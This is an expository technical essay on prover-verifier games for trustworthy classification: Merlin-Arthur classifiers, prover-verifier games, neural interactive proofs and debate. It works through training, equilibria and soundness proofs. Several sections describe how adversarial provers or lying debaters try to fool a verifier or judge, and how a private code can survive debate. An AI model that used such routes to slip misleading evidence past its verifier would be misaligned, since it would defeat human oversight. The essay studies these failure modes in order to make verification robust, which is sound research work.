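1. Train Arthur on whole images, like an ordinary classifier.
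2. Take a batch of images and have Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask for every image.
3. Adjust Arthur to lower the weighted loss on the masked images.
4. If the selectors are neural networks, hold Arthur fixed, then adjust Merlin to lower Merlin's loss and Morgana to raise Morgana's.
5. After the last batch, go through the same images without masks, again training Arthur as an ordinary classifier. Then return to step 2.

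The paper's printed algorithm has the wrong sign in Morgana's update, so implementing it as printed would train Morgana to help Arthur. *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Sharma, 2022), slides by one of the paper's co-authors, correctly has Morgana maximise the loss.

The paper doesn't explain why training includes a pass over unmasked images. The pass probably keeps Arthur from learning to abstain regardless of the input, since only the correct class counts as a right answer on a whole image.

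### One update, with numbers

Suppose that training has reached the code in which a patch of sea stands for "boat" and a patch of sky stands for "island". Given a patch of sea, Arthur's probabilities are 0.80 for "boat", 0.05 for "island" and 0.15 for "don't know". Given a patch of sky, they are 0.05 for "boat", 0.80 for "island" and 0.15 for "don't know". The batch has one boat photograph and one island photograph, and γ is 0.75.

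Merlin sends the patch of sea from the boat image, which gives a loss of −log 0.80, or 0.22 (using natural logarithms). Morgana sends the patch of sea from the island image. The acceptable answers are "island" and "don't know", which have a combined probability of 0.20, so the loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61. The weighted total is 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 1.61 = 1.26. The two patches of sky give the same figures.

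Arthur's network computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how one gradient step changes the scores for sea, if we adjust them directly with a step size of 1. (Real training adjusts the network's weights, in much smaller steps.)

| Arthur's response to sea | Boat | Island | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score from Merlin's message | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
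| Change in score from Morgana's message | −0.60 | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| Total change in score | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.41 |
| Probability before the step | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the step | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Morgana's message dominates the update, both because γ gives it three times the weight and because Arthur's answer to it was so bad. Most of the probability that "boat" loses goes to "don't know", which started out three times as likely as "island". Arthur's weighted loss falls from 1.26 to 0.84, even though Merlin's loss on sea rises from 0.22 to 0.48.

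Suppose Arthur now gives "boat" a probability of 0.50 when it receives a hull. Merlin's loss for sending the hull is 0.69, so sea is still the better choice after this one step. But if both selectors keep sending sea, further steps lower the probability that Arthur gives "boat" when it receives sea towards 0.25. Once that probability falls below 0.50, Merlin gets a lower loss by sending the hull. Islands have no hulls for Morgana to send, so each hull that Merlin sends only raises the probability that Arthur gives "boat" when it receives a hull.

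Trained networks show a similar change. Wäldchen and colleagues ran the game on five of the MNIST digits with and without Morgana. With Merlin alone, Arthur made few errors even when the masks kept very few pixels, although those pixels revealed little about the digit. With Morgana present, Arthur made more errors at small mask sizes, and the estimate of how much information passed through the code fell to zero. That estimate is a lower bound, so zero doesn't prove that no code remained. But we would expect errors to rise if Merlin could no longer communicate the digit through the choice of pixels.

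### How much weight to give Morgana

The weight γ decides how exclusive a feature must be before Arthur will name a class. Suppose Merlin sends some feature from boats *m* times for every time that Morgana sends it from an island. If Arthur can set its answer to this feature separately, minimising the weighted loss gives

$$A(\text{boat}) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,m}{(1-\gamma)\,m + \gamma}$$

At γ = 0.75, a feature that both selectors send equally often gets a probability of 0.25, the value that sea was approaching above. "Boat" becomes more likely than not only when *m* is greater than 3. At γ = 0.5, the threshold would be 1. A high γ makes Arthur abstain more readily, which helps soundness but hurts completeness. At γ = 0, Morgana has no influence on Arthur, and the game is purely cooperative.

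Wäldchen and colleagues always set γ above 0.5 when they want good soundness. They used 0.75 in the digit experiments that report variation between runs and 0.67 in an experiment with census data. In the README for their training code, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues give example commands that set gamma to 2, which is impossible on the paper's scale. The code may instead use the ratio of Morgana's weight to Merlin's, in which case 2 would correspond to a γ of 0.67.

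### Searching for masks

An image has too many possible masks for a selector to try them all. One solution is to run an optimiser separately on each image. Wäldchen and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It allows pixels to be partly selected by giving each one a value between 0 and 1, with all the values adding up to at most *k*. It improves these values over up to 200 steps, and the selector then keeps the *k* pixels with the highest values.

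The other solution is to train a U-Net, a neural network designed to divide images into regions, to produce a mask in one go. A U-Net is a natural candidate because choosing pixels is a lot like marking out an object. It has to learn from the training images which pixels to choose and apply this to new images, whereas an optimiser can test masks against Arthur on each new image.

The researchers also tried a hybrid, with a U-Net as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. This setup gives Arthur a tough opponent but puts Merlin at a disadvantage on the test set, because only Morgana can run a new search on each image.

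### One classifier for all classes

Chang and colleagues suggested extending their game to more classes with three players per class, or thirty for ten digits, though in practice they let several players share a network. Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons for using one Arthur instead. Images of every class contain edges and corners, so the early layers of a shared network learn from more varied data. Its output can also reflect that each image belongs to only one class, because raising the probability of one label lowers the others. Arthur's "don't know" is equivalent to all the separate discriminators in the earlier game rejecting their evidence.

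Anil and colleagues go further and merge Merlin and Morgana into a single prover that argues for a randomly chosen class.

### Mask size and hidden pixels

If *k* is large, Merlin can usually send a feature that occurs in only one class, so Arthur can be both complete and sound. If *k* is very small, such a feature may not exist, and Arthur then has to trade completeness against soundness, no matter how well both Merlin and Arthur play. The limit *k* can also apply to things other than pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier*, for example, applies the same training to concepts.

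The hidden pixels need a value too, because Arthur's network takes a complete image as input. For the digits, Wäldchen and colleagues list a fixed value of 0.3. They don't explain the choice, but MNIST digits are white on black, so if the hidden pixels were filled with black, Arthur couldn't tell them from visible background. That would matter because a black pixel in the right place can distinguish one digit from another.

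Any way of filling in the masked pixels can create shapes that aren't in the original image. The paper's appendix shows a mask that keeps a cat-shaped region of a plain black picture. When random noise fills the rest, a classifier detects a cat. Merlin could draw a digit in the background of an image in the same way. But Morgana could draw digits there too, so Arthur would learn to abstain on them. Arthur also trains on masked images, so the fill isn't new to him, unlike the blacked-out patches that classifiers are given in many tests of saliency maps.

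### When the training becomes unstable

Training three networks with conflicting objectives doesn't always converge. If Arthur becomes so sound that Morgana can't fool it, Morgana's U-Net has little to learn from, and its training diverges. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the U-Net takes a while to recover and exploit it. The hybrid version uses an optimiser for Morgana instead, because an optimiser starts afresh on each image and can find a new weakness at once.

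Wäldchen and colleagues also tried another way to keep Morgana learning when Arthur was already sound. They trained one U-Net for each class, solely to convince Arthur that any image belonged to that class. The U-Net for the true class served as Merlin, and whichever of the others misled Arthur most served as Morgana. This was meant to give every network something useful to learn even when Arthur was sound. But over ten training runs, this version was much less stable than the simple U-Nets. The researchers suspect that networks which both help and attack Arthur react more strongly when Arthur shifts between completeness and soundness.

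The other versions varied little between runs, and larger masks made training more stable. With small masks, the players moved back and forth along the trade-off between completeness and soundness. Arthur also tended to abstain on one class while staying highly complete on the other. Completeness is measured on the worse class, so this lowered it sharply. The researchers suggest adding a penalty to keep completeness even across the two classes. Setting γ above 0.5 also made training more stable by pushing Arthur firmly towards soundness.

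A training run can be useful even if it doesn't converge, because one can save the networks at a good point and measure their completeness and soundness. In the census experiment, the researchers chose the epoch with the highest completeness among those with at least 90 percent soundness. For the digits, they always used the networks after 12 rounds.

### Does Merlin know the answer?

All players have access to the labels during training. Whether Merlin also receives them at test time is less obvious, and this determines what completeness measures. If Merlin needs the true label to choose a feature, the system can't classify an unlabelled photograph.

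Chang and colleagues avoid the problem. Their selectors do receive the label during training, which tells them whether their role is factual or counterfactual. At test time, the researchers run the selector for every class and tell each one that it is factual, regardless of the true label. On a negative review, the selector for "positive" therefore plays the factual role, which it played only on positive reviews in training. The researchers justify this with their theory, in which selectors in both roles end up choosing the same kinds of words.

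The paper by Wäldchen and colleagues formally defines a selector as a function of the input alone. But most of the selectors it goes on to describe need more than that:

| Version of Merlin | Does it receive the true label at test time? |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Yes. It searches for the mask that maximises the probability of the correct class, so it has to know which class that is. |
| One U-Net per class | Yes. The true label decides which network acts as Merlin. |
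| Single U-Net | Unclear. The algorithm passes the label to Merlin in one line and leaves it out in another. |

Sharma's slides have the same inconsistency, and the README doesn't specify the U-Nets' inputs. In the paper's appendix, Merlin is also written as a function of both the image and its label when completeness is estimated from a finite test set.

When Merlin is given the true label, a completeness of 91 percent means that in at least 91 percent of the images in each class, Merlin found a feature that convinced Arthur of the correct class. This measures how often someone who already knows the answer can prove it. According to the appendix, one can always use Merlin with Arthur to obtain the correct class, but that would be circular here because this Merlin needs the correct class as input. Needing a label isn't a problem for an auditor who wants the evidence behind a decision already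 on record, since the auditor can give Merlin that decision as the label.

If the single U-Net receives only the image, it has to infer which class its selected features should support. The system could then classify new photographs, so its completeness, which is its accuracy on its worse class, is fairly comparable to an ordinary classifier's accuracy on that class.

With two classes, a user can run a Merlin that needs a label once with "boat" and once with "island", and accept an answer only if exactly one attempt convinces Arthur. Given the wrong label, Merlin tries to maximise the probability of the wrong class, as Morgana does, so soundness limits how often it succeeds. With 91 percent completeness and 95 percent soundness, the true label convinces Arthur on at least 91 percent of boats and the false one on at most 5 percent. The procedure would then classify at least 86 percent of boats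 correctly, and likewise for islands. Wäldchen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of such a procedure.

Morgana should have the label in any case. An adversary that had to guess the class would sometimes guess wrong and select features that support the correct one, which would make Arthur seem sounder than it is.

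## Which rules of communication produce a verifier that can be trusted?

In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, each selector sends one feature, and Arthur judges every feature separately without seeing the rest of the image. Anil and colleagues instead use a single prover, whose message can be any list of numbers, and their verifier may also look at the input. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has two rival provers take turns in front of a judge, who sees both sides' messages before deciding. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier question one or two provers.

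| Design | What the verifier sees | Messages per decision | Do rival messages arrive together? | Who settles its strategy first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One selected feature | One | No | Neither, as training alternates |
| Anil and colleagues | The message and some or all of the input | One | There is no rival | The verifier, in the versions that work in theory |
| Irving and colleagues, on digits | The revealed pixels | Four or six, in turn | Yes | The judge |
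| Hammond and Adam-Day | The input and the answers to its questions | Several, in turn | The provers are not rivals | The verifier, in theory |

A verifier that sees the input can use many more kinds of message. For example, it can use the factors 89 and 97 to confirm that 8,633 is not prime, but only if it knows that the number is 8,633. But the message then no longer shows what the decision was based on, because the verifier may have used anything else in the input. Arthur sees only the feature, so the feature contains everything used in the decision.

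### One prover that always argues for "yes"

The game of Anil and colleagues concerns a question with the answer "yes" or "no". The prover sees the input and sends a message, and the verifier then gives a probability to each answer. With *V* for those probabilities, the losses are

$$L_{\text{verifier}} = -\log V(\text{correct answer})$$

$$L_{\text{prover}} = -\log V(\text{yes})$$

When the correct answer is "yes", the prover and verifier have the same loss, so the prover helps. When it is "no", the prover can lower its loss only by raising the verifier's. One network therefore plays both Merlin and Morgana.

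The verifier must be too weak to answer the question alone, or it will learn to ignore the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues limit the size of its network or how much of the input it can see. They argue that no deliberate limit is needed when the problem is hard enough, since it is easy to build a network that can check a solution to a large search problem but can't find one.

When there are more than two classes, this prover argues for a random one. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this is awkward after training. With ten digits, only one message in ten argues for the right digit, so most messages don't lead to a classification. A user could run the prover once for each digit, but that would take ten times as much computation.

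### Eight orders of play

The prover always sends its message before the verifier answers, but the order in which the players choose their strategies can vary. A strategy is a full set of network weights, which determines how a player would respond to any input. Because the two losses conflict, training can't minimise both, so the theory concerns the strategies at which the players would stop changing.

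In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own strategy. In the earlier example of interlocking, the selector and classifier that were stuck on the less informative sentence were in a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses its strategy first, taking into account that the other will follow with its best response.

The input can also become known before, between or after these choices. That makes eight orders, two in which the players choose simultaneously and six in which one of them leads. Anil and colleagues worked out whether the equilibria of each order match the protocols that are complete and sound:

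| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, input | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, input, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
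| Input, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Input, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Input, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier receives the input before choosing its strategy. If the number is 8,633, for example, always answering "not prime" gives zero loss without any multiplication, but this strategy is useless for the next number.

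The coordination problem arises when both players choose at once. Suppose the prover sends random numbers and the verifier ignores them and guesses. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because multiplying the numbers doesn't help the verifier if they aren't factors, and the prover gets no benefit from sending real factors while the verifier ignores them.

Flood-the-zone is named after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. Anil and colleagues demonstrate it with a small problem called the binary erasure channel. The input is 0 or 1, and the prover always argues for 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which is a single token. One token is available only when the input is 1, another only when it is 0, and the rest are available in both cases. In the boat example, 1 corresponds to "boat", and the tokens correspond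 to a hull, a palm tree and various patches of sea.

Suppose boats and islands are equally common and the prover has to choose its strategy first. Its best strategy is to reveal nothing by always sending sea. It never sends a palm tree, because that would reveal an island. If it never sends a hull either, the verifier can do no better than a probability of 0.5, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If it sends the hull from half of the boats, the verifier assigns those a probability of 1, but sea now comes from islands twice as often as from boats. The verifier therefore lowers its probability of "boat" for sea to 0.33, and the prover's average loss rises to 0.82. If the prover sends the hull from nine boats in ten, the loss is 1.32.

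This follows from the logarithm in the prover's loss. The verifier's best reply to a message is the true chance of a boat given that message, and those chances average 0.5 whatever the prover does. The logarithm penalises a probability below 0.5 more than it rewards one equally far above it, so the prover's loss is lower when the verifier always answers 0.5 than when its answers vary. A prover trained to maximise the average probability would do equally well either way.

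### Why the verifier should go first

When the verifier moves first and commits to accepting only two factors that multiply to the number, the prover's best response is to send real factors whenever they exist, so the verifier's loss is zero. The verifier has a higher loss if its rule accepts some false proof, because the prover will find that proof, or if its rule rejects every proof for some composite number. Only a complete and sound rule gives the verifier the lowest loss.

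It makes no difference whether the prover learns the input before or after choosing its strategy, because a strategy can specify a different message for every input. Fixing the verifier's strategy before the prover's also resembles what happens after someone releases a trained verifier, when its weights stay the same but anyone can search for messages that fool it.

The proof assumes that the verifier can choose a perfectly complete and sound rule. This assumption is reasonable for factors, but Wäldchen and colleagues note that for many classification problems, including those in their own experiments, no such rule exists once the size of the feature is limited.

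Training rarely follows the order that the theory recommends. Training the verifier as the leader requires calculating how the prover will respond to each small change in the verifier's weights, which often takes too much computation. Anil and colleagues instead update the two networks in turn with ordinary gradient steps, which amounts to looking for a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium in which the verifier leads is also a Nash equilibrium, so this search can find the right one, but it can also end in the coordination problem.

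For the binary erasure channel, gradient descent provably ends with a verifier that accepts only hulls. Suppose the prover starts by sending the hull from half of the boats, the palm tree from half of the islands, and sea from the rest. Sea is then equally likely to come from either, so the verifier gives it a 0.5 probability of "boat". On boats, the hull convinces the verifier better than sea does, so the prover sends the hull more often. On islands, sea works better than the palm tree, so the prover sends more sea. Once it sends the hull from 90 percent of boats and the palm tree from only 10 percent of islands, 90 percent of sea patches come from islands, and the verifier's probability of "boat" for sea drops to 0.1. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and adds a little smoothing to the verifier's loss. When the prover leads, gradient descent provably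 ends with a prover that sends only sea.

### Freezing the verifier

High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is checking anything. It may have learned to recognise some habit in the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer, and a new prover might not have the same habit. Anil and colleagues therefore test a trained verifier by freezing its weights and giving the prover's side more resources. They either keep training the prover against the frozen verifier or use an optimiser to adjust each message directly so that the verifier outputs "yes".

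The paper applies this test to the binary erasure channel, with 16 tokens, and to a visual search task called FindThePlus. Each FindThePlus image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels wide. The prover argues that the plus is blue. (One passage in the paper makes red the "yes" class, but the figures show the prover defending blue.) The verifier sees the image only through four small windows, whose positions depend on the prover's message, so it needs advice on where to look.

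For comparison, they trained a second pair of networks on each task in which the prover always helped the verifier to the correct answer.

| Task and training | "Yes" inputs accepted | "No" inputs rejected, after more prover training | "No" inputs rejected, with optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure channel, helpful prover only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
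| FindThePlus, prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus, helpful prover only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's tables label the figures for "no" inputs as precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, but that can't be right. The two classes are equally common and the verifier accepts every "yes" input, so precision would be at least 50 percent even if it also accepted every "no" input. The captions mention specificity, the share of "no" inputs that the verifier rejects, which can be zero. A specificity of zero means that the verifier trained with a helpful prover accepted every false claim.

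In FindThePlus, the networks learned a sensible protocol. If the image has a blue plus, the prover sends its location, and one of the verifier's windows moves there. If the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier checks that patch and rejects it.

These results are good, but the problems are very easy, and the researchers chose what to report in a way that makes the results look better. They trained on the erasure channel until the verifier passed the test. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The coordination problem also seems to have mattered in practice. To keep the verifier from ignoring the messages early on, they first trained the prover to classify the images itself until it was right about 80 percent of the time.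 Fully training the prover on this task first made the results worse.

A passed test, like a measured soundness value, covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The researchers acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that their optimiser didn't find. Still, the test takes little compute, and it fully exposed the weakness of the cooperative verifiers. It also suits an image classifier, because an auditor can keep Arthur's weights fixed while training a new Morgana.

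### When the verifier can make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day ask what happens to the theorem if no perfect rule is available. They use the looser standard of interactive proofs, which tolerates some errors. The completeness error is the highest chance, over all "yes" inputs, that the verifier rejects the intended prover's case. The soundness error is the highest chance, over all "no" inputs and all provers, that the verifier accepts. A protocol is valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. A verifier that accepted at random 70 percent of the time, whatever the input, would have errors of 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. A valid protocol therefore has to do better than blind guessing on every input.

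Under this standard, the theorem provably fails in both directions. For some problems that have valid protocols, an equilibrium in which the verifier leads can be invalid, and a valid protocol can fail to be an equilibrium.

The second failure is fairly harmless. In the example, the verifier accepts every "yes" input and accepts one "no" input with probability 3/8. The prover can raise that probability to 5/8 by changing its message, so the players are not in equilibrium. But soundness is already measured against the worst-case prover, so the protocol is still valid, with an error of 5/8.

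An invalid equilibrium is more serious. It can occur because the players' losses are averages over all inputs, while validity depends on the worst input. Suppose that half of all inputs are "yes" inputs and that a verifier can follow one of two rules:

| Rule | Completeness error | Soundness error | Valid? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every "yes" input, toss a coin on every "no" input | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.35 |
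| Be right 99% of the time on common inputs and 1% of the time on rare ones | 0.99 | 0.99 | No | 0.06 |

Here, rare inputs make up 1 percent of the total and include some of each kind. A verifier minimises its average loss by using the second rule, although anyone with a rare input can expect the wrong answer. Hammond and Adam-Day give much the same explanation for their example, in which one input is so common that the verifier has an overriding incentive to get it right.

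The two theorems are consistent because Anil and colleagues assume that an error-free rule exists. Such a rule has zero loss on every input, so it is the best choice both on average and in the worst case. Without one, the rule with the lowest average loss can differ from the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, as in the table.

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the theorem by changing the losses. Their verifier minimises the sum of its worst loss on any "yes" input and its worst loss on any "no" input, while the prover tries to lower the first and raise the second. They prove that a protocol is then valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading. Nobody can measure the worst case over inputs outside the dataset, but they show that ordinary training on averages is enough for sufficiently regular problems. For other problems, they show that one can add an adversary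 that searches for difficult inputs.

The completeness and soundness that Wäldchen and colleagues measure don't depend on an equilibrium. But they are averages within each class, so they too can be high even when Arthur is usually wrong on a rare kind of image.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier and prover exchange several messages. Complexity theory gives a rough idea of how much this could help, because it classifies the problems that a fast verifier could settle with an ideal prover. A verifier that receives a single message and never accepts a false proof can settle the problems in NP, in which every "yes" answer has a short proof. If the verifier may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake, a single message can settle the problems in a class called MA, for Merlin-Arthur. A long exchange can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class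 of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

Adding a second prover extends the range again, to a class called NEXP, provided the provers can't communicate during the exchange. The verifier can then cross-examine them, as a detective might question two suspects in separate rooms. These results are about what a protocol makes possible in principle for idealised computers, so we can't use them to predict what two neural networks will learn.

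In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide if two graphs of about ten points had the same pattern of connections. Its network had too few layers to distinguish many of the pairs, while the prover's had more. With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. But the task happens to suit queries very well, because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and query the prover for the corresponding point in the other. A verifier that receives only one message can't do this, and with two provers the method was harder to learn.

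In the second, more realistic experiment, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether a Python program solved a given programming problem. Each of the 4,877 problems came with one correct solution and one into which a model had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, a stronger model. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on transcripts of exchanges in which it had done well.

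All of the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The verifier did best when it questioned a single prover or two cooperating provers, each of which improved accuracy by around 11 percent. Its accuracy improved less in debates, where it questioned both sides. To estimate the worst case, the researchers ran the models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier judged wrongly every time. The protocol with two cooperating provers had the fewest.

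Part of this advantage came from the training method. The verifier that worked alone rejected nearly everything, and training it only on its correct verdicts reinforced this tendency. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose a great deal while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, so the gap between them must have narrowed. Verifiers in debates had the same tendency, and their worst-case results also improved markedly. The researchers suspect that debate about code is lopsided because one side has to find only a single bug, while the other has to defend every line.

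In some versions, known as zero-knowledge proofs, the prover tries to reveal nothing beyond the answer. This could protect private data or keep others from copying a model. But it would defeat the purpose of a classifier whose evidence people are meant to inspect, because the prover would be hiding that evidence.

### Two debaters and one judge

Irving and colleagues have two players with opposing claims take turns making statements, and a judge picks the winner. They hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

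One of their examples shows how rivalry can make a large claim easy to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Alice has to give two numbers that add to 169, say 95 below 500 and 74 above, and at least one of them must be false. Bob points to the false one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

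"AI safety via debate" tested debate with selected features on the MNIST digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels and then frozen, so its strategy was fixed before either debater played. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge saw all the revealed pixels together and chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

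| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, if the liar can change its claim | Honest side wins, if the liar has to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is not quite comparable with the second, because the judge in the last column chose between two digits instead of ten, though the honest side had to defeat all nine possible lies to win an image. The third column is a fairer comparison, because any wrong answer among the ten digits counted as a win for the liar. The judge still did better there than on random pixels, even though an opponent had chosen half of what it saw.

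Making the liar commit to a false digit in advance helps the honest side, because an uncommitted liar can reveal ambiguous pixels first and later choose the false digit that fits them best. Moving second is also an advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest side won 90.4 percent of the time moving second and 87.4 percent moving first.

The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. A 5 shares most of its strokes with an 8, so the best way to show that it isn't an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Merlin could send that evidence because the masks used by Wäldchen and colleagues can include black pixels.

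The debaters in this experiment searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows how well honesty does when both sides play strongly. Since neither debater was a trained network, the results don't show whether trained debaters would play that well.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything to the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. The judge could still learn about other pixels from the debaters' claims. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take the claim as true. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal games, but they ran no formal study.

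### A code that works in debate

Since debate includes an adversary, one might expect it to rule out private codes just as Morgana does. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which it doesn't. Their idea is easiest to follow with six images arranged in a ring, in which each image shares one feature with each of its neighbours:

| Image | Class | Features | Merlin sends |
|---|---|---|---|
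| 1 | Boat | A, B | A |
| 2 | Island | B, C | B |
| 3 | Boat | C, D | C |
| 4 | Island | D, E | D |
| 5 | Boat | E, F | E |
| 6 | Island | F, A | F |

Every feature occurs in one boat image and one island image, so each has a precision of 0.5 and carries zero bits of information about the class. Yet Arthur can classify all six images correctly if it receives Merlin's and Morgana's features together.

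For image 1, Merlin sends A. If Morgana sends B, Arthur receives A and B, and only image 1 contains both. If Morgana also sends A, Arthur receives only A, which could come from image 1 or image 6. Merlin would have sent F for image 6, so Arthur can conclude that the image is image 1. The same reasoning works for the other five images, so Morgana cannot cause an error.

If Arthur has to judge each feature separately, the code no longer works. Whichever class Arthur names when it receives A, one of the selectors can send A from the other class. Arthur's best compromise is to accept, for example, B and C as evidence for a boat and E and F as evidence for an island. Merlin then succeeds on images 1, 3, 4 and 6, while Morgana fools Arthur on images 2 and 5. Completeness and soundness are both 67 percent. (That they are even this high with worthless features is due to asymmetric feature correlation,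 a property of the dataset that matters for the guarantees.)

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee that Merlin's feature is informative by itself whenever the debate goes well. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that such a guarantee would need further restrictions on the data or on Arthur. Debate can still provide excellent evidence in this example when Morgana sends a different feature from Merlin, because no other image contains both features. Arthur relies on the code only when both selectors send the same feature.

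The judge in the digit experiment is suitably restricted because it learned from random pixels before it met either debater, so it could not learn which features Merlin tends to send. Shown only A, a judge of that kind would give a boat and an island equal probability. Unlike Arthur, however, it can't learn to read evidence better during the game. If the verifier does learn alongside its provers, having it judge each message separately is safer, because Morgana can then test every feature that Arthur accepts when Merlin's message isn't there to correct the result.

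## What do the measured error rates prove about the selected features?

Someone checking the classifier can measure Arthur's completeness and soundness, but would rather know the precision of Merlin's features. Wäldchen and colleagues proved two theorems that connect the error rates to the precision without requiring a model of the data distribution (which inputs occur and how often).

### Why the data distribution is hard to model

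Matching images are usually too rare to count, so the alternative is to keep the visible pixels, have a model fill in the hidden ones many times, and look at the classes of the completed images. The answer depends on how the model fills in the hidden pixels, which can go wrong in two opposite ways.

One is to fill in each hidden pixel independently, which made the cat-shaped region of a black picture, described earlier, look like a cat. In real pictures, the pixels around a black region are often black too, and filling in the hidden pixels with black would have made the cat disappear.

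A generative network trained on photographs learns both such regularities and accidental ones. Suppose that every ship in the training photographs is on water, and that a faulty classifier recognises only the water. If we keep just the ship and have the network complete the picture, it adds water. The classifier then outputs "ship", so the ship appears to be good grounds for the decision, although the classifier can't recognise one. Wäldchen and colleagues give a similar example in which photographs of horses usually carry a source tag, and the network adds the tag whenever it is given a horse. A network trained on the same data as the classifier is likely to share its biases, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

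Wäldchen (2023) points out in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that there is no known way to bound the generative network's error. Checking the network against real data would take many samples for each of many possible features, more than even the largest datasets contain.

### A guarantee against a perfect adversary

The simpler theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, one that finds a misleading feature whenever an input contains one. Merlin can follow any strategy at all. Call an input a failure if Arthur doesn't give the correct class on Merlin's feature, or if Morgana can make Arthur name the wrong class. Abstaining on Merlin's feature therefore counts as a failure, but abstaining on Morgana's doesn't. Let ε be the share of failures when Arthur plays as well as possible against this Merlin and a perfect Morgana:

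$$\varepsilon = \min_{\text{Arthur}}\ \max_{\text{Morgana}}\ P(\text{a random input is a failure})$$

The theorem states that we can set aside a share ε of the inputs so that, among the rest, Merlin's features fix the class. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take the Arthur that achieves ε and set aside all of its failures.
2. Pick any remaining input, such as a boat photograph from which Merlin sends a hull. Arthur must answer "boat" when it receives this hull, or the photograph would have been a failure.
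3. Suppose that one of the remaining island photographs contains the same hull. Morgana could send it, and Arthur would again answer "boat", because its answer depends only on the feature.
4. That island photograph would then be a failure, but we have set all the failures aside. So none of the remaining islands contains the hull.

Among the remaining inputs, every feature that Merlin sends has a precision of 1. Unlike the theorem of Chang and colleagues, this one doesn't require features to be independent. The argument also works for an Arthur that isn't optimal, provided that we count that Arthur's failures.

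A perfect Morgana is realistic when there are few enough features to try every selection. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census data with 14 attributes per person. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven attributes and 9,908 ways to choose at most seven, so a computer can easily test every choice for every person. Modelling the distribution of this data is still difficult, and a bad model leads to wrong explanations.

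### The fish-and-fruit dataset

The theorem covers only the inputs that remain, while a checker will want to know a feature's precision in all of the data. We might hope that the average precision over all inputs is at least 1 − ε. Wäldchen and colleagues show that it need not be, using a dataset of 14 images:

| Class | Six images | One more image | Merlin sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fish or many fruits | A different single fish in each | All six fruits | A fish, if there is one |
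| One fruit or many fish | A different single fruit in each | All six fish | A fruit, if there is one |

Arthur accepts any fish as evidence for the top class and any fruit as evidence for the bottom one. This works for the 12 images with a single item but fails for the two crowded images. The image with six fruits belongs to the top class but has no fish for Merlin to send, and Morgana can send any of its fruits to make Arthur name the bottom class. The image with six fish fails in the same way. The failure rate is therefore 2/14, or 1/7.

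Yet each fish and each fruit occurs in exactly two images, one from each class. Every feature that Merlin sends therefore has a precision of 0.5 and carries zero bits of information about the class, although 1 − ε is 0.86. Without the two crowded images, each item occurs only once and determines the class, as the theorem requires. With a hundred fish and a hundred fruits instead of six of each, the failure rate would fall to 1/101, but the precision would still be 0.5.

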